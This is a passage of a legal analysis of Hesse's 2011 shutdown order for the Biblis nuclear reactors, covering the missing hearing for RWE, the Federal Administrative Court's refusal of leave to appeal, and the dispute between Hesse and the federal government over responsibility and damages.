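The court also said that a reassessment of the safety concept could matter only to the legislature and to future licensing procedures. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the Atomic Energy Act allows authorities to impose new requirements on existing plants and to revoke their licences when the conditions for them lapse. Röttgen's objection was practical. He told the committee that if the assumptions behind a plant's safety may be inadequate, the state cannot wait months for legislation before it acts. Ronald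 Pofalla, who headed the chancellery, thought that even a fast law would have taken several weeks.

Their point would be stronger if the government had accepted the opposition's offer to pass a shutdown law the following week. It is still a good reason not to treat the court's statement as a general rule. A supervisory authority needs to be able to act on new knowledge while parliament deliberates, provided it can say what that knowledge is and why it matters for the plant in question.

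### An order that named a weakness

Suppose the ministry had written a different order for Biblis A. The facts in this example are invented. RWE has shown that it can cool the reactor with emergency diesel generators if an earthquake cuts the plant off from the grid, but its proof assumes that tankers can deliver more fuel after several days. Fukushima showed that one natural disaster can destroy both the power lines and the roads, and nobody has examined this combination for Biblis.

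In this imaginary order, the ministry halts power operation for at most three months, or until RWE supplies the missing proof if that happens sooner. It explains that it considered ordering extra fuel tanks and mobile generators while the reactor kept running, but RWE would need six weeks to install them. It says it will lift the order as soon as they are ready.

| Ground | Actual order | Imaginary order |
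|---|---|---|
| Conditions of section 19(3) | Events in Japan call for a new assessment of older plants | Nobody has examined a named accident at Biblis A, and Fukushima showed that it is possible |
| Discretion | The federal government and the premiers have decided | The ministry compares a halt with two other measures and gives its own reasons |
| Proportionality | Three months, to match the political review | Until RWE closes the gap, and no longer than three months |

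The imaginary order would meet Schulze's test for a suspicion of danger, because it names an accident and a missing proof. It would probably also satisfy the Hessian court if new knowledge counts as a changed situation. But it would fail on Ossenbühl's narrow reading, which requires harm to be sufficiently probable. RWE could dispute the order's facts, for instance by showing that the plant already had enough fuel. Such an argument would be of little use against the actual order, which contained no claim about Biblis that RWE could disprove.

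To satisfy the rules on discretion, the ministry would have had to identify the weakness and also compare a shutdown with other measures itself. If it had described the fuel problem and then written that the premiers had decided on a shutdown, it would have repeated its earlier error. The comparison would also supply most of the argument for proportionality, because it would explain why the reactor must stop and when it may start again. A shutdown suits the fuel problem because an idle reactor needs less cooling, so its emergency fuel lasts longer.

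The order could have been based on a real weakness instead of the invented one, such as the risk of a terrorist aircraft crash, which Becker's *Editorial* faulted the ministries for leaving out. Winter reads the 2008 Brunsbüttel ruling to mean that terrorist attacks are not part of the residual risk and require precautions. A specific accident, a technical study and a judgment of the highest administrative court would then have supported the order. Even lawyers who demand a change since licensing might have accepted the order, because the threat became apparent only after the authorities licensed Biblis.

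The ministry would have had difficulty justifying a three-month shutdown. Hesse had let the reactors run for nine years after investigators finished studying the risk in 2002, and the ministry would have had to explain why they must stop that week. The pause would not have strengthened the buildings. If the risk was intolerable, the logical step was to order better protection or revoke the licences, and the state might then have owed RWE compensation.

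## Whether RWE had to be heard first, and what the federal court decided

The ministry's failure to hear RWE before issuing the Biblis A order was enough on its own to make the order unlawful, so even a well-founded order could have failed in court.

### The rule on hearings and its exceptions

The German states' administrative procedure acts are largely identical to the federal act, so the relevant sections have the same numbers in Hesse's act. Section 28(1) contains the basic duty to hear the person whose rights an order affects.

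Section 28(2) lets the authority omit the hearing if the circumstances of the case do not call for one. The Act gives five examples. The first is that an immediate decision appears necessary because delay would be dangerous or because the public interest requires it. Another is that a hearing would make the authority miss a deadline on which the decision depends. Because these are only examples, an authority can also argue under the general clause, as Hesse did, that a hearing was unnecessary for some other reason.

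An order may still stand if the authority wrongly left out a hearing. Under section 45, the authority can cure the error by holding the hearing later, until the end of the last court stage that examines facts. Under section 46, a claimant cannot have an order annulled solely because of a procedural error that obviously did not influence the decision.

| Provision | Rule | What Hesse did |
|---|---|---|
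| Section 28(1) | The authority hears the person first | Its officials accepted that this was the normal course |
| Section 28(2), first example | No hearing if the decision cannot wait | It did not plead urgency |
| Section 28(2), general clause | No hearing if the circumstances do not call for one | It argued that RWE already knew the plan and had commented on it |
| Section 45 | A later hearing cures the error | It held none |
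| Section 46 | An error that obviously changed nothing does not justify annulment | Its officials later said that a hearing would have changed nothing |

Günther Veit, who dealt with legal questions in the ministry's nuclear department, wrote in a note the day after the 2013 judgment that a hearing helps to establish the facts, makes the procedure transparent and makes people more willing to accept the result. He told the Hessischer Landtag's committee of inquiry that it can also improve the decision, because the authority may learn something it had overlooked and correct itself. A hearing can improve the decision only if the authority is still able to change its mind.

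### How the ministry came to leave out the hearing

The federal ministry's letter reached Hesse on the afternoon of 16 March 2011. Guntram Finke, the head of the nuclear department, told the committee that he immediately rang Ute Stettner, who ran the office of the minister, Lucia Puttrich. He offered to forward the letter to RWE so that the company could start preparing its comments. Stettner asked him not to, because Puttrich wanted the matter dealt with quickly.

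By Finke's account, Puttrich decided the same day that there would be no hearing, although he had recommended one. Because RWE had already announced that it would shut Biblis A down, he agreed to have his department check whether the ministry could justify leaving the hearing out. But Stettner and Puttrich said that the subject had come up only that evening or the next morning, when officials were already drafting the order. Puttrich said that she had asked an open question about whether the law allowed exceptions and what the other states were doing, and had followed the department's advice.

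The drafts in the Hessischer Landtag's report are consistent with both accounts. Matthias Ullrich, Veit's deputy, sent Finke a first version at 19:09 on 16 March that still allowed for a hearing, with blanks for the dates of the letter inviting RWE to comment and of the reply, and for the reasons for rejecting RWE's points. The second version, sent at 9:45 the next morning, contained the passage that appeared in the final order. This fits Stettner's memory that the drafting raised the problem. But Ullrich said he learned only that morning what Finke and the minister had discussed, so his first draft does not rule out Finke's account. Everyone agreed that the hearing was dropped for lack of time.

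Ullrich meant the passage as a safeguard. The orders in the other states did not mention a hearing. The Hessian officials wanted to document that they had considered one, and Ullrich thought that giving no reason for omitting it would have been an obvious error. He discussed the wording by telephone with Siegfried de Witt, a lawyer who already advised the ministry on Biblis and later represented it in court.

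After the judgment, the Greens asked whether formal errors in the federal ministry's "request" had lost Hesse the case (Hessischer Landtag, 2013). The error over the hearing was Hesse's own. Finke said that the federal text covered only the substantive grounds and did not mention a hearing, and Puttrich confirmed that the state had worked on this part itself.

At 17:48 on 17 March, Sylvia Schmidt of Hesse's justice ministry also warned the state's environment ministry in comments on the draft orders, which she had been able to examine only briefly. She wrote that what RWE knew from the media was probably not enough to justify leaving out the hearing, and advised the environment ministry to give more detailed reasons. She added that the ministry might be able to plead urgency for Biblis A if its experts agreed, and that it could correct the error later if necessary. To avoid paying damages,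 she suggested trying to reach an agreement with the operators.

The environment ministry adopted only her corrections to the notice telling RWE how to sue. Finke said that the rest of the memo contained nothing new, and that he and Stettner had agreed he would read it and throw it away. Stettner did not remember such an agreement and had kept her copy. Puttrich and Karin Gätcke of the premier's office pointed out that Schmidt had expressly reserved judgment because she did not know what the authorities had told RWE. They said the environment ministry knew the facts better.

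This is a fair reading of the memo, but it does not help the ministry much. The ministry's additional facts were RWE's press release, a staff meeting at the plant, and public assurances by Chancellor Angela Merkel and Premier Volker Bouffier that talks with the operators were under way. The officials had no details of those talks. Ullrich conceded that this was the weakness of his passage, because he could not write that anyone had discussed the order with RWE without knowing whether it was true.

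Pleading urgency, as Schmidt suggested, would also have been difficult. Finke's own experts had seen no pressing danger at Biblis, and the ministry did not order immediate enforcement, which it would have been expected to do if the reactor could not safely run for another week. Schmidt did not suggest pleading urgency for Biblis B, which was already offline.

### Why RWE's public statements were not enough

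The best argument for the ministry is that a hearing would have served no purpose. Veit argued that by 18 March RWE knew about the coming three-month halt, its legal basis, the event that had prompted it and the government's reasoning. Röttgen, the federal minister, had publicly named both Biblis reactors on 15 March, and RWE had announced the same day that it would take Biblis A off the grid. Veit therefore thought it seemed formalistic to send the company a letter asking for its views.

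De Witt went further and argued that a hearing had in effect taken place. The law prescribes no particular form for one, and Merkel had said she was in contact with the companies. RWE had then declared that it would comply. In his view, RWE had therefore been informed and had responded.

The Hessian court rejected this. As Ullrich described the judgment to the committee, the judges held that the competent authority, which they took to be Hesse's ministry, must itself take the initiative. Merkel's talks could not replace a hearing by the ministry, which had taken no part in them. The judges also held that an authority must explain why it dispenses with a hearing, and they found the order's explanation too brief.

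On the first point, the court's answer depends on who had the power to decide, and Hesse maintained that the federal government had taken over that power. But the ministry's argument has a weakness either way, because knowing that an order is coming is different from having a chance to dispute the facts behind it. RWE issued its press release a day before the federal ministry sent the states its reasons, so the company could not have been responding to them. Nor did RWE's promise to comply mean that it agreed, and it had also announced that it would examine the orders.

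A telephone call might have been enough to give RWE a hearing. When Finke asked the plant's manager whether RWE intended to sue, he could also have asked whether the company saw any reason why the events in Japan were not relevant to Biblis. If he had passed the answer on to the decision-makers, Hesse would have had a much better argument that it had held an informal hearing.

### Why the ministry held no hearing during the lawsuit

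When RWE sued on 1 April, the ministry could still have held the hearing. Formally, it had until the Hessian court finished with the case in February 2013, but a hearing could no longer have changed the orders after they expired on 18 June 2011.

Veit and Finke discussed the possibility once or twice and decided against it, confident that the passage in the order would hold up in court. Finke recalled that a law firm the state had considered hiring had raised the issue, but the ministry chose de Witt instead and defended the order as a whole. Neither official asked Puttrich for a decision. The Hessischer Landtag's committee found no sign that Bouffier or his office had dealt with the question.

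The officials also had a more principled reason. Veit told the committee that a hearing is more than a formality, since the ministry would have had to consider whether to revise its decision. He thought it disproportionate to reopen a federal government decision of national importance because of what he regarded as a small legal risk. De Witt agreed that a later hearing has to be honest, meaning that the authority must be prepared to change the order. The federal ministry knew RWE's arguments, and he believed it would not change its position.

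This view of what a later hearing requires is sound. It also means that Hesse's ministry did not think it could give RWE a real hearing at all. An authority's inability to reconsider its own order is a more serious problem than a missing letter, and holding no hearing did not solve that problem.

Meanwhile, the ministry and RWE were corresponding about the plant's safety. RWE submitted its report for the national safety review by 21 April. On 29 April, the Reactor Safety Commission adopted assessment criteria that did not match the questions the operators had answered. RWE asked for time to revise its report. Finke wrote to the federal ministry on 9 May that he agreed with RWE in principle on technical grounds, although the timetable did not allow for a revision.

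This correspondence covered much of what RWE might have said in a hearing. But it was for a review of all German plants, and nobody was asking RWE whether the shutdown should continue. On 20 May, Finke wrote to the federal ministry that he felt he could not make his own assessment as long as the federal government was exercising the power to decide.

By then there was a good reason to reconsider the orders, because the commission had delivered its results. De Witt took them to show neither a danger nor a suspicion of danger, even at the older plants. Finke asked the federal ministry whether Biblis had to stay shut. The ministry replied on 15 June, three days before the orders expired, that the decision had been Hesse's all along. The orders therefore ran their full term without either ministry hearing RWE on whether to lift them early.

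### What the Federal Administrative Court decided

On 20 December 2013, the Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's complaints against the refusal of leave to appeal (7 B 18.13 and 7 B 19.13). In such proceedings, the court decides only whether there is a reason to admit an appeal. It takes no evidence and does not review in general whether the lower court was right. Under the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, there are three such reasons: the case raises a legal question of fundamental importance, the judgment departs from a decision of one of the highest courts, or the lower court made a procedural error that may have affected its judgment.

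The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2019) summarised the test for the first of these in a later case. The complaining party must identify a question of law that the highest courts have not yet answered and that would matter for the outcome of the appeal. An answer must also be needed to keep the case law uniform or to develop the law.

This last condition makes a judgment with two independent grounds hard to attack. If Hesse had asked whether a suspicion of danger is enough for a shutdown under section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, and the federal judges had said yes, the result would have been the same. The orders would still have been unlawful because RWE had not been heard. A party in Hesse's position therefore has to show a reason for an appeal against each ground. If it fails on one, the court can reject the complaint without examining the other.

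Hesse lost on the question of whether it had to hear RWE first. World Nuclear News reported that the order was formally unlawful because nobody had consulted RWE, and de Witt told the committee that both courts had disagreed with him on this point. The federal court could therefore leave the substantive questions open, including what counts as a suspicion of danger and whether the shutdown was proportionate.

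This limited decision was enough for RWE because it made the judgments final. In a later damages suit between RWE and Hesse, the civil courts would have to accept that the orders were unlawful. But the decision did not settle how section 19(3) works, so the Hessian court's interpretation remained that of a single higher administrative court, without the federal court's approval.

The federal decision concerned orders against one company, and the court upheld the result of the Hessian ruling without having to endorse the Hessian judges' views on nuclear safety. The World Nuclear News report is easy to misread on this point because its headline called the "German nuclear shutdown" unlawful and the article described the federal decision as backing up the Hessian ruling.

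In *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit* ("Relevance of procedural errors and installation safety"), a commentary on the first of the two decisions, the public lawyer Klaus Gärditz writes that the federal government hastily proclaimed the moratorium before the phase-out legislation was in force and directed Hesse to shut the reactors down. The haste explains why Hesse held no hearing, but it would justify the omission only if the danger itself had required such speed. If Gärditz is right that the federal government directed the closure, the hearing the courts demanded would also have had a practical problem, because the ministry did not think it could act on what RWE told it.

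### Whether a hearing would have changed anything

Hesse's witnesses were sure that hearing RWE would not have changed the outcome. Finke told the committee that the state ministry would have issued the order whatever RWE said, because the federal ministry would have insisted on it. De Witt said that Röttgen would not have changed the decision. If that is true, the state lost on a point that made no practical difference, and section 46 seems meant for exactly this situation.

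The Federal Administrative Court does apply section 46, for example in its July 2012 judgment on the new Berlin airport, which Lippert discusses in *Die Bedeutung der Oeffentlichkeitsbeteiligung im Urteil des BVerwG*. The claimants had argued, among other things, that the approval of the airport was unlawful because the authorities had violated a right to be heard.

But section 46 requires it to be obvious that the error had no influence on the decision. This is easiest to show when the law leaves the authority no choice. If a permit ends by law when its holder turns 70, and nobody disputes the holder's age, a hearing cannot change the result. Section 19(3), however, lets the authority choose whether and how to intervene. Facts that an operator presents can make one lawful option look better than another, so it is seldom obvious that a hearing would have had no effect.

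An authority also should not be excused from the duty to listen because its mind was already made up. Otherwise the duty would bind only authorities that were still undecided. The testimony of Finke and de Witt is probably accurate as a prediction, but it is a poor defence because it describes a ministry that was unwilling or unable to do what section 28 required.

It is also unclear whether section 46 applies. It restricts a claimant's right to have an order annulled, but by 2013 there was nothing left to annul, and RWE was asking only for a declaration that the orders had been unlawful. Read literally, the section does not make an unlawful order lawful. A reasonable reply is that a claimant should not be able to obtain after an order expires what it could not have obtained while the order was in force. Even so, Hesse would have had to show that the missing hearing obviously made no difference.

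If it had been heard, RWE could have pointed out that the overhaul of Biblis B made a ban in March unnecessary. For Biblis A, it could have proposed bringing forward the overhaul planned for June. It could also have offered to keep both reactors off the grid voluntarily. Such an agreement would have given the governments their three months and, as Schmidt had noted, reduced the risk of a damages claim.

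It is less clear that RWE would have agreed to this. Its chief executive later asked the state for written confirmation, which suggests that RWE preferred an order to a voluntary halt. But the wording of the order was not yet fixed when the federal letter arrived. Ullrich's first two drafts would have required the ministry's consent before Biblis A could restart, whereas by May officials were noting that RWE did not need it. A hearing might have changed terms like these even if it had not prevented the shutdown.

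The ministry's most practical objection to a hearing was lack of time. Finke thought that the ministry could probably not have completed one by 18 March. He emailed the federal letter to his colleagues at 16:59 on 16 March, and the ministry faxed the orders at 12:51 on the 18th. If he had sent the letter to RWE at the same time, the company would have had almost 44 hours to respond. A hearing must leave enough time to study the matter and prepare a reply, and 44 hours is very little for a decision about a nuclear power station. But a short hearing would have been easier to defend than none, especially if the ministry had explained why it could not wait longer. It could also have issued the orders a few days later. Puttrich recalled that people were already criticising Hesse for being the last state to act, but that is a political reason for hurrying and has little to do with reactor safety.

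Several officials argued instead that Hesse would have lost even after a perfect hearing, because the orders were also unlawful in substance. That is true of the Hessian court, which had said so, but less certain of the federal court. Without the procedural error, Hesse could have asked the federal judges to decide whether a suspicion of danger is enough under section 19(3), a question that was unsettled in 2011. The state might still have failed, because the finding that the ministry had not exercised its discretion concerned the reasons in one particular order and raised little new law.

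The argument was also awkward for the state. Finke and de Witt both said that RWE's damages claim would rest on the substantive errors, not on the missing hearing. If the missing hearing had been the only error, Hesse could have argued that RWE would have lost the same revenue after a proper one. The state's witnesses played down this less expensive error when they insisted that the hearing did not matter because the order was unlawful anyway.

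## Whether Hesse or the federal government was responsible

Hesse's environment ministry signed the shutdown orders, but it took their legal basis and most of their reasoning from a letter that the federal environment ministry had sent two days earlier. The two governments later disagreed about who had made the decision. Whichever was responsible would owe any damages, which could be large, and RWE sued both.

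On 15 March 2011 Günther Veit, a lawyer in the state ministry's nuclear department, wrote in a note that a temporary shutdown could lead to a damages suit. He cited two claims Hesse had faced in the 1990s. RWE had demanded about 1.8 million marks for a three-day standstill, and Siemens about 220 million marks for one of several months. No court had ever ordered the state to pay. Ute Stettner, who ran the minister's office, told the Hessischer Landtag's committee of inquiry that damages had played no role in the ministry's thinking at the time.

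### How a state loses a decision to the federal government

Only Hesse could send RWE an order, but the federal ministry could take over the power to decide by issuing an instruction under Article 85(3) of the Basic Law. Volker Bouffier, Hesse's premier, told the committee that such federal decisions can be very detailed, and recalled countless arguments in Hesse about anchor bolts.

The Federal Constitutional Court set out the rules for federal instructions to states in 1990, in a dispute over a reactor at Kalkar. An instruction must be clear enough for the state to recognise it as one and work out what it requires. Unless the matter is urgent, the federal government must also let the state comment first. The state must then obey, even if it considers the content unlawful. It can ask the Constitutional Court whether the federal government was entitled to give the instruction and gave it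 properly, but not whether the content complies with the Atomic Energy Act. The only exception is an instruction that would endanger life or other important interests so gravely that nobody could answer for it, and a three-month reactor shutdown falls far short of that.

Wieland, the constitutional lawyer, had suggested that Hesse might have had a duty to go to the Constitutional Court to challenge a plainly unlawful instruction. The 1990 ruling would have made that difficult. It allowed Hesse to complain that the instruction was unclear or that nobody had asked for its views, but not to argue that Fukushima had revealed no danger at Biblis, which was the order's real weakness.

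Hesse therefore had good reason to call the letter an instruction, because an instruction would have left the state no choice and made the federal ministry responsible for the substantive errors. But the federal government told the Bundestag that each state had to examine for itself whether to issue an order.

### The meetings in Berlin on 15 March

Chancellor Angela Merkel met the premiers of the five states concerned on the morning of 15 March. By Bouffier's account, the federal environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, presented the reasons for closing the seven oldest reactors and gave section 19(3) as the legal basis. Bouffier asked whether the provision would hold up, and Gerald Hennenhöfer, the ministry's head of reactor safety, answered by citing earlier cases. Bouffier, who had never dealt with a nuclear order before, was satisfied. Nobody objected. Merkel remembered many questions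 but no legal debate, and she told the committee that nobody had used the term "decision-making competence".

Bouffier argued that the premiers' agreement changed nothing, because the federal government had already decided on the closures without them. Hesse's ministers still thought on the evening of 14 March that the moratorium would not affect Biblis, which supports his account. But at the press conference after the meeting he presented the state order as something "we decided together today". Röttgen called the plan a joint legal and political position of the federal government and the states. A premier can agree to use his own state's powers without anyone instructing him, so the meeting alone does not prove a transfer.

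The environment ministers met that afternoon to settle the details. Lucia Puttrich, Hesse's minister, had flown to Berlin for it, but Bouffier called her back to Wiesbaden for a press conference. Guntram Finke, the head of her nuclear department, attended alone. He told the committee that he had kept quiet during the political discussion and spoken up when it turned to the work itself. He said he could not justify the shutdown on technical grounds and needed a clear text from the federal ministry. The other states agreed. According to Finke, Röttgen then promised an order ready for signature by the next day and thereby took over the decision.

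Röttgen said it was completely out of the question that he had promised this. He argued that an order has to deal with an individual plant, and that his whole proposal was for the states to act on their own responsibility. Hennenhöfer said he had offered help with the wording but had expressly refused to give the states the instruction they wanted.

Another federal official, Gerrit Niehaus, who led the unit that supervised nuclear power plants, contradicted his superiors. He told the committee that Finke was clearly right that the states were to receive a text they could issue as it stood. But he also remembered Hesse's representative asking whether there would be an instruction. The answer, which he attributed to Hennenhöfer, was that the states would get something, but it would not have "instruction" written at the top.

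Niehaus's account is the most convincing, partly because it is awkward for both governments. It explains why Finke went home expecting a finished order and why Röttgen could insist that no instruction existed. It also means Hesse knew before the letter arrived that the federal ministry did not want to call it an instruction.

Neither ministry produced official minutes of the meeting. Finke wrote his note of it on 5 February 2013, three weeks before the Hessian court's judgment, when the state was already defending a lawsuit. Niehaus wrote informal minutes soon after the meeting. He recorded that the federal ministry would "propose" a uniform text, which suggests an offer. But he also recorded that the states would carry out the safety review using their power to act towards the operators, which is the power a state keeps when the federal government takes over the decision.

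### The letter of 16 March

Hennenhöfer sent the same letter to all five states at 14:19 on 16 March. In the first part, he reported that the federal government and the premiers had decided to review every reactor and to take the seven oldest off the grid. The second part contained the legal argument that Hesse later used in its order. In the third part, he asked the states to base their orders on section 19(3) and to give the second part as their reasons, to keep enforcement uniform.

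The ministry's legal unit had written the letter in several stages, which the Hessischer Landtag's committee reconstructed from the files:

| Version | Who decided on the closures | What the states had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | The federal government | No request; the federal government would enforce the closures together with the states |
| 16 March, 10:42 | The federal government and the premiers | Use section 19(3) as the legal basis |
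| 16 March, 12:30 | The same | Use section 19(3) and give the ministry's text as the reasons |
| 16 March, 14:19 (sent) | The same | The same |

Two of the changes bear on who was responsible. After consulting Hennenhöfer, officials brought in the premiers as joint decision-makers, which spread the political responsibility. They added the request to use the ministry's reasons after Hennenhöfer asked, in an email about the 10:42 version, whether the states could adopt the text word for word, and wrote that this "has been promised."

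In 2015 the federal government told the Bundestag that the letter was a general note on how to interpret section 19(3), and that nobody had called on the states to use particular wording. That description fits the first draft much better than the letter Hennenhöfer sent. The government's claim that the states had wanted a text is better supported, because all the witnesses agree on it. The government can also point out that a request can be refused.

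The government's statement that the supervisory unit had taken part in drafting the letter has the same problem. Niehaus said his deputy had approved a text labelled as a note, without addressees or the final request. If the deputy had seen that request, Niehaus said, he would have realised it was the order his own unit was supposed to be writing. Niehaus called this trickery. Hennenhöfer blamed poor coordination for the duplicate work and denied that his department had disagreed about the content.

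Hennenhöfer and Röttgen both told the committee that the states could have added reasons specific to their plants or given different reasons. Hennenhöfer conceded that nobody had discussed this at the meetings on 15 March. The letter does not mention it either. In its unused draft, the supervisory unit allowed the states to add reasons but asked them to make clear that the order would be justified without them.

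The federal government told the Bundestag that this draft contained elements needed for a transfer of competence, which the ministry had not intended. Hennenhöfer similarly explained that he had not used it because he wanted to prevent anyone from claiming later that the federal ministry had taken over the decision. He also considered the hearing a formality for the states to deal with. The ministry had therefore considered a transfer and avoided one. This strengthens its legal position, but it also suggests that the ministry wanted to control the reasons without taking responsibility for the result.

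At least one lawyer in the federal justice ministry read the letter as Hesse did. He noted that it was probably an instruction under Article 85(3), although the polite wording left some doubt. If it was, he wrote, the states had no discretion, even if they thought the closure unlawful. He also found that the environment ministry had not even begun to offer a tenable argument for the closure. His ministry did not pass this on, because the justice minister, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, did not want any legal opinion to leave the ministry.

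On 17 March the official asked the environment ministry whether the letter was a binding instruction. After a telephone call he withdrew the question for the time being. A written answer that day would have prevented most of the later argument, since Hesse had not yet sent its orders.

Veit thought no such answer was necessary. He told the committee that in administrative language "we ask you" is clear enough when it comes from the supervising ministry. Every state had acted on the letter, and nobody in the federal ministry had telephoned three days later to ask what they were doing. This is a reasonable account of how officials behave but a weaker legal argument. The 1990 ruling requires clarity so that a state knows when the decision is no longer its to make, and the federal ministry had told the states the day before the letter that they would not get an instruction. Even Niehaus, who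 called the letter an act of federal supervision, said it was not an instruction.

The federal government also told the Bundestag that it had taken no position on the hearing because the decision was not its own. But on 11 April, after RWE had sued, the ministry recommended that the states order immediate enforcement if necessary. The government said that this recommendation was not binding either.

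### How Hesse turned the letter into an order

Finke was dismayed by the letter. His department agreed that section 19(3) was the only possible basis for a temporary shutdown, but thought the federal reasoning did not meet the section's conditions. He telephoned Stettner at once and told her the text was nowhere near sufficient. He did not suggest that Hesse could refuse. All the witnesses from the state ministry said that the department considered the letter binding.

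Siegfried de Witt, the ministry's outside lawyer, gave the same advice. He knew the safety files on Biblis and saw neither a danger nor a suspicion of danger there. He therefore told Matthias Ullrich, the official drafting the order, that the federal demand was unlawful but that Hesse had to comply. He used the word "instruction" for any binding exercise of federal decision-making competence, whatever its title. His advice was correct if the federal letter was an instruction. If the letter was only a drafting aid, Hesse was about to issue an order that its own lawyer considered unlawful, although nothing obliged it to.

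Finke, Puttrich and Stettner discussed the department's objections on 16 March. According to Finke, they considered two options. Puttrich could instruct her officials to write the order, but the officials would then record their doubts in a detailed memo. Finke pointed out that this would give RWE the beginnings of its statement of claim in the ministry's own files. Alternatively, the ministry's leadership could take responsibility, so that the department would not need to put anything on file. Finke said that they chose the second option, and that his staff continued only as a "qualified typing service".

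Puttrich denied that she had formally released anyone. She said that she had understood Finke's reluctance to sign and that the department had carried on working. Mark Weinmeister, her state secretary, described the exchange of drafts as completely normal. But the order left the ministry without any officials' initials, which Finke took as proof that his superiors had accepted the arrangement. He and Puttrich agree that the department was not supposed to change the federal reasoning, which is the most important point for liability.

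Ullrich's first draft shows that he had few grounds for justifying the order. Under proportionality, he wrote that it was suitable, necessary and proportionate "because", followed by dots and a question mark. He told Finke he had left difficult points like this one open, and by the next morning he had removed the sentence. He also corrected the federal letter's legal citation, which referred to the third sentence of section 19(3), although the power to halt a plant is listed in the second.

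He also considered liability. In the email accompanying the first draft, he wrote that the order might be unlawful and amount to a breach of official duty. For that reason, and on de Witt's advice, he had expressly mentioned the decision by the federal government and the premiers. De Witt recalled recommending that the order also make clear that Hesse was acting at the federal ministry's demand. Puttrich and Weinmeister told the Hessian state parliament's committee that they had not seen this draft. Puttrich added that she had not known de Witt had raised the question of liability.

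This precaution hurt the state's case because the Hessian court took the reference to a decision made by others as a sign that the ministry had not exercised its own discretion.

### The alleged promise to cover the cost

Hesse also said that the federal government had promised to protect the states from claims. Bouffier told the committee that he was quite certain of this. He recalled asking at the meeting on 15 March who would be responsible if the power companies resisted, and being told that the federal government would not leave the states out in the rain. He did not think anyone had used the word "damages". When members asked why he had not obtained the promise in writing, he said that premiers and chancellors do not deal with each other that way.

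Puttrich and Karin Gätcke, who ran the premier's office, confirmed that Bouffier had reported the promise on the same day. Neither had attended the meeting, so they could confirm only what he told them. Their testimony still makes it less likely that he invented the promise after RWE sued.

The best evidence comes from federal officials. In a November 2011 email, Finke recorded a telephone call with Axel Vorwerk, an official in the federal environment ministry. He wrote that Vorwerk had told him Merkel assured Bouffier of an exemption from liability, using the phrase about the rain. On 27 November 2012, the ministry's state secretary, Jürgen Becker, wrote to Hesse about the lawsuit and objected to the state's account of who had made the decision. He warned that if Hesse lost because of that account, the agreements about sharing the burdens of the moratorium might not cover the damages. This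 warning suggests that Hesse had been offered some protection.

Becker (not the lawyer Peter Becker) told the committee that he could not explain the letter. He supposed his officials had drafted it, and that it should perhaps have referred to "alleged" agreements. Merkel, Röttgen and Ronald Pofalla, the head of her chancellery, did not remember a promise. Merkel also said that damages had not come up at the meeting. Hennenhöfer thought someone might well have used the phrase about the rain, but as a political statement. He was certain there had been no exemption from liability and doubted that the chancellor had the authority to grant one.

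Bouffier's and Hennenhöfer's accounts differ less than they seem to, because Bouffier also called the assurance a political promise. Someone probably assured the states that they would not have to bear the consequences alone. That assurance would have been difficult to enforce in court, because it named no amount and nobody had settled whether it covered Hesse's own mistakes, such as its failure to hold a hearing.

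By late 2012 the disagreement was also damaging the joint defence. Puttrich replied to Peter Altmaier, Röttgen's successor, on 11 December that Hesse would do everything it could to have RWE's suits dismissed. If the suits did succeed, she wrote, it should not be because the two governments disagreed about competence. She saw no reason for the federal government to contradict Hesse's account or question the agreement on costs. Hennenhöfer later told the committee that he could not understand why the governments were fighting each other instead of resisting the companies' claims together.

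### What the committee concluded

By the end of the inquiry, both governments accepted most of the facts:

- The federal government chose the legal basis and presented it to the premiers, who agreed.
- The states asked for a written text, and the federal ministry supplied one.
- The federal ministry did not call its letter an instruction.
- Only Hesse could issue the orders for Biblis, and it did.
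- Hesse wrote the passage on the hearing itself.

What remained in dispute was the legal meaning of the letter, and whether the states had been free to depart from it.

The committee's majority sided with Hesse. Its April 2016 report found that decision-making authority had passed to the federal environment ministry and that the ministry then controlled the procedure centrally, including the handling of immediate enforcement and the safety review. The majority also found that the federal government had made a political promise to accept liability.

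This parliamentary finding did not bind any court. The majority consisted of Bouffier's CDU and the Greens, its coalition partner since 2014, and its conclusion suited Bouffier, who was still premier. Party loyalty cannot fully explain the conclusion, however, because Merkel and Röttgen also belonged to the CDU. Each government defended the position that would cost it less, and the federal government kept to its position after a Social Democrat took over the environment ministry.

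The other three parties dissented, the SPD and Die Linke in a joint report and the FDP in a separate one. The FDP did so even though it had governed with the CDU in both Hesse and the federal government in 2011.

The Greens had been more critical in opposition. In her questions of February 2013, Dorn had referred to Bouffier's view that the federal government would bear any damages. She had also asked whether Hesse had pressed for a clear instruction. According to the testimony, Hesse's representative asked for a binding text, and probably for an instruction. The federal ministry refused to call the text an instruction, and Hesse went ahead anyway.

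The majority was right about who made the political decision, but its legal conclusion is harder to accept. The federal ministry had deliberately avoided issuing an instruction and had let the states know this, so it is doubtful that the letter met the constitutional requirement of clarity. The strongest counterargument is that a ministry should not be able to escape responsibility by leaving out one word while dictating the legal basis, the reasons and the duration. A court could have accepted this, but Hesse would have had to explain why it did not insist on a formal instruction once it had recognised that the order was probably unlawful.

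### How the governments could have shifted the cost

If RWE had won damages from Hesse, the state could have tried to recover them from the federal government under Article 104a(5) of the Basic Law. A federal statute is supposed to set out the details of this liability, but parliament has never passed one. The Federal Administrative Court has still applied the article directly, but only to a core of serious breaches, especially intentional ones.

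If Hesse had paid RWE the full 235 million euros and then sued the federal government in Leipzig, it would have had to show that federal officials seriously breached their duties and that this caused the loss. Niehaus would have been its most useful witness, because he said his superiors had knowingly drafted an unlawful order. The federal government would have replied that it had only offered a text, and that Hesse's lawyers had recognised the text's defects before the state signed. It could also have pointed to the lack of a hearing, which made the orders unlawful regardless of the federal reasoning.

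This may help explain why Hesse's witnesses insisted that a damages claim would rest on the substantive errors. Those errors came from the federal text, while the missing hearing was the state's mistake. Hesse could expect to recover less if a court gave more weight to the hearing.

Hesse could also have relied on Article 104a(2), under which the federal government bears the expenditure that results when states act on its commission. Hesse would not have had to prove a serious breach under this provision. But the provision concerns the cost of carrying out federal tasks, and it is uncertain whether it extends to damages for carrying them out unlawfully.

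In the same month that the committee submitted its report, the regional court in Bonn ruled on the operator EnBW's suit against the federal government and Baden-Württemberg for about 261 million euros. According to Lang and Lang, who relied on the court's press release, the court rejected the claim against the federal government because it had not issued the shutdown order. The claim against the state failed because EnBW had not challenged the order.

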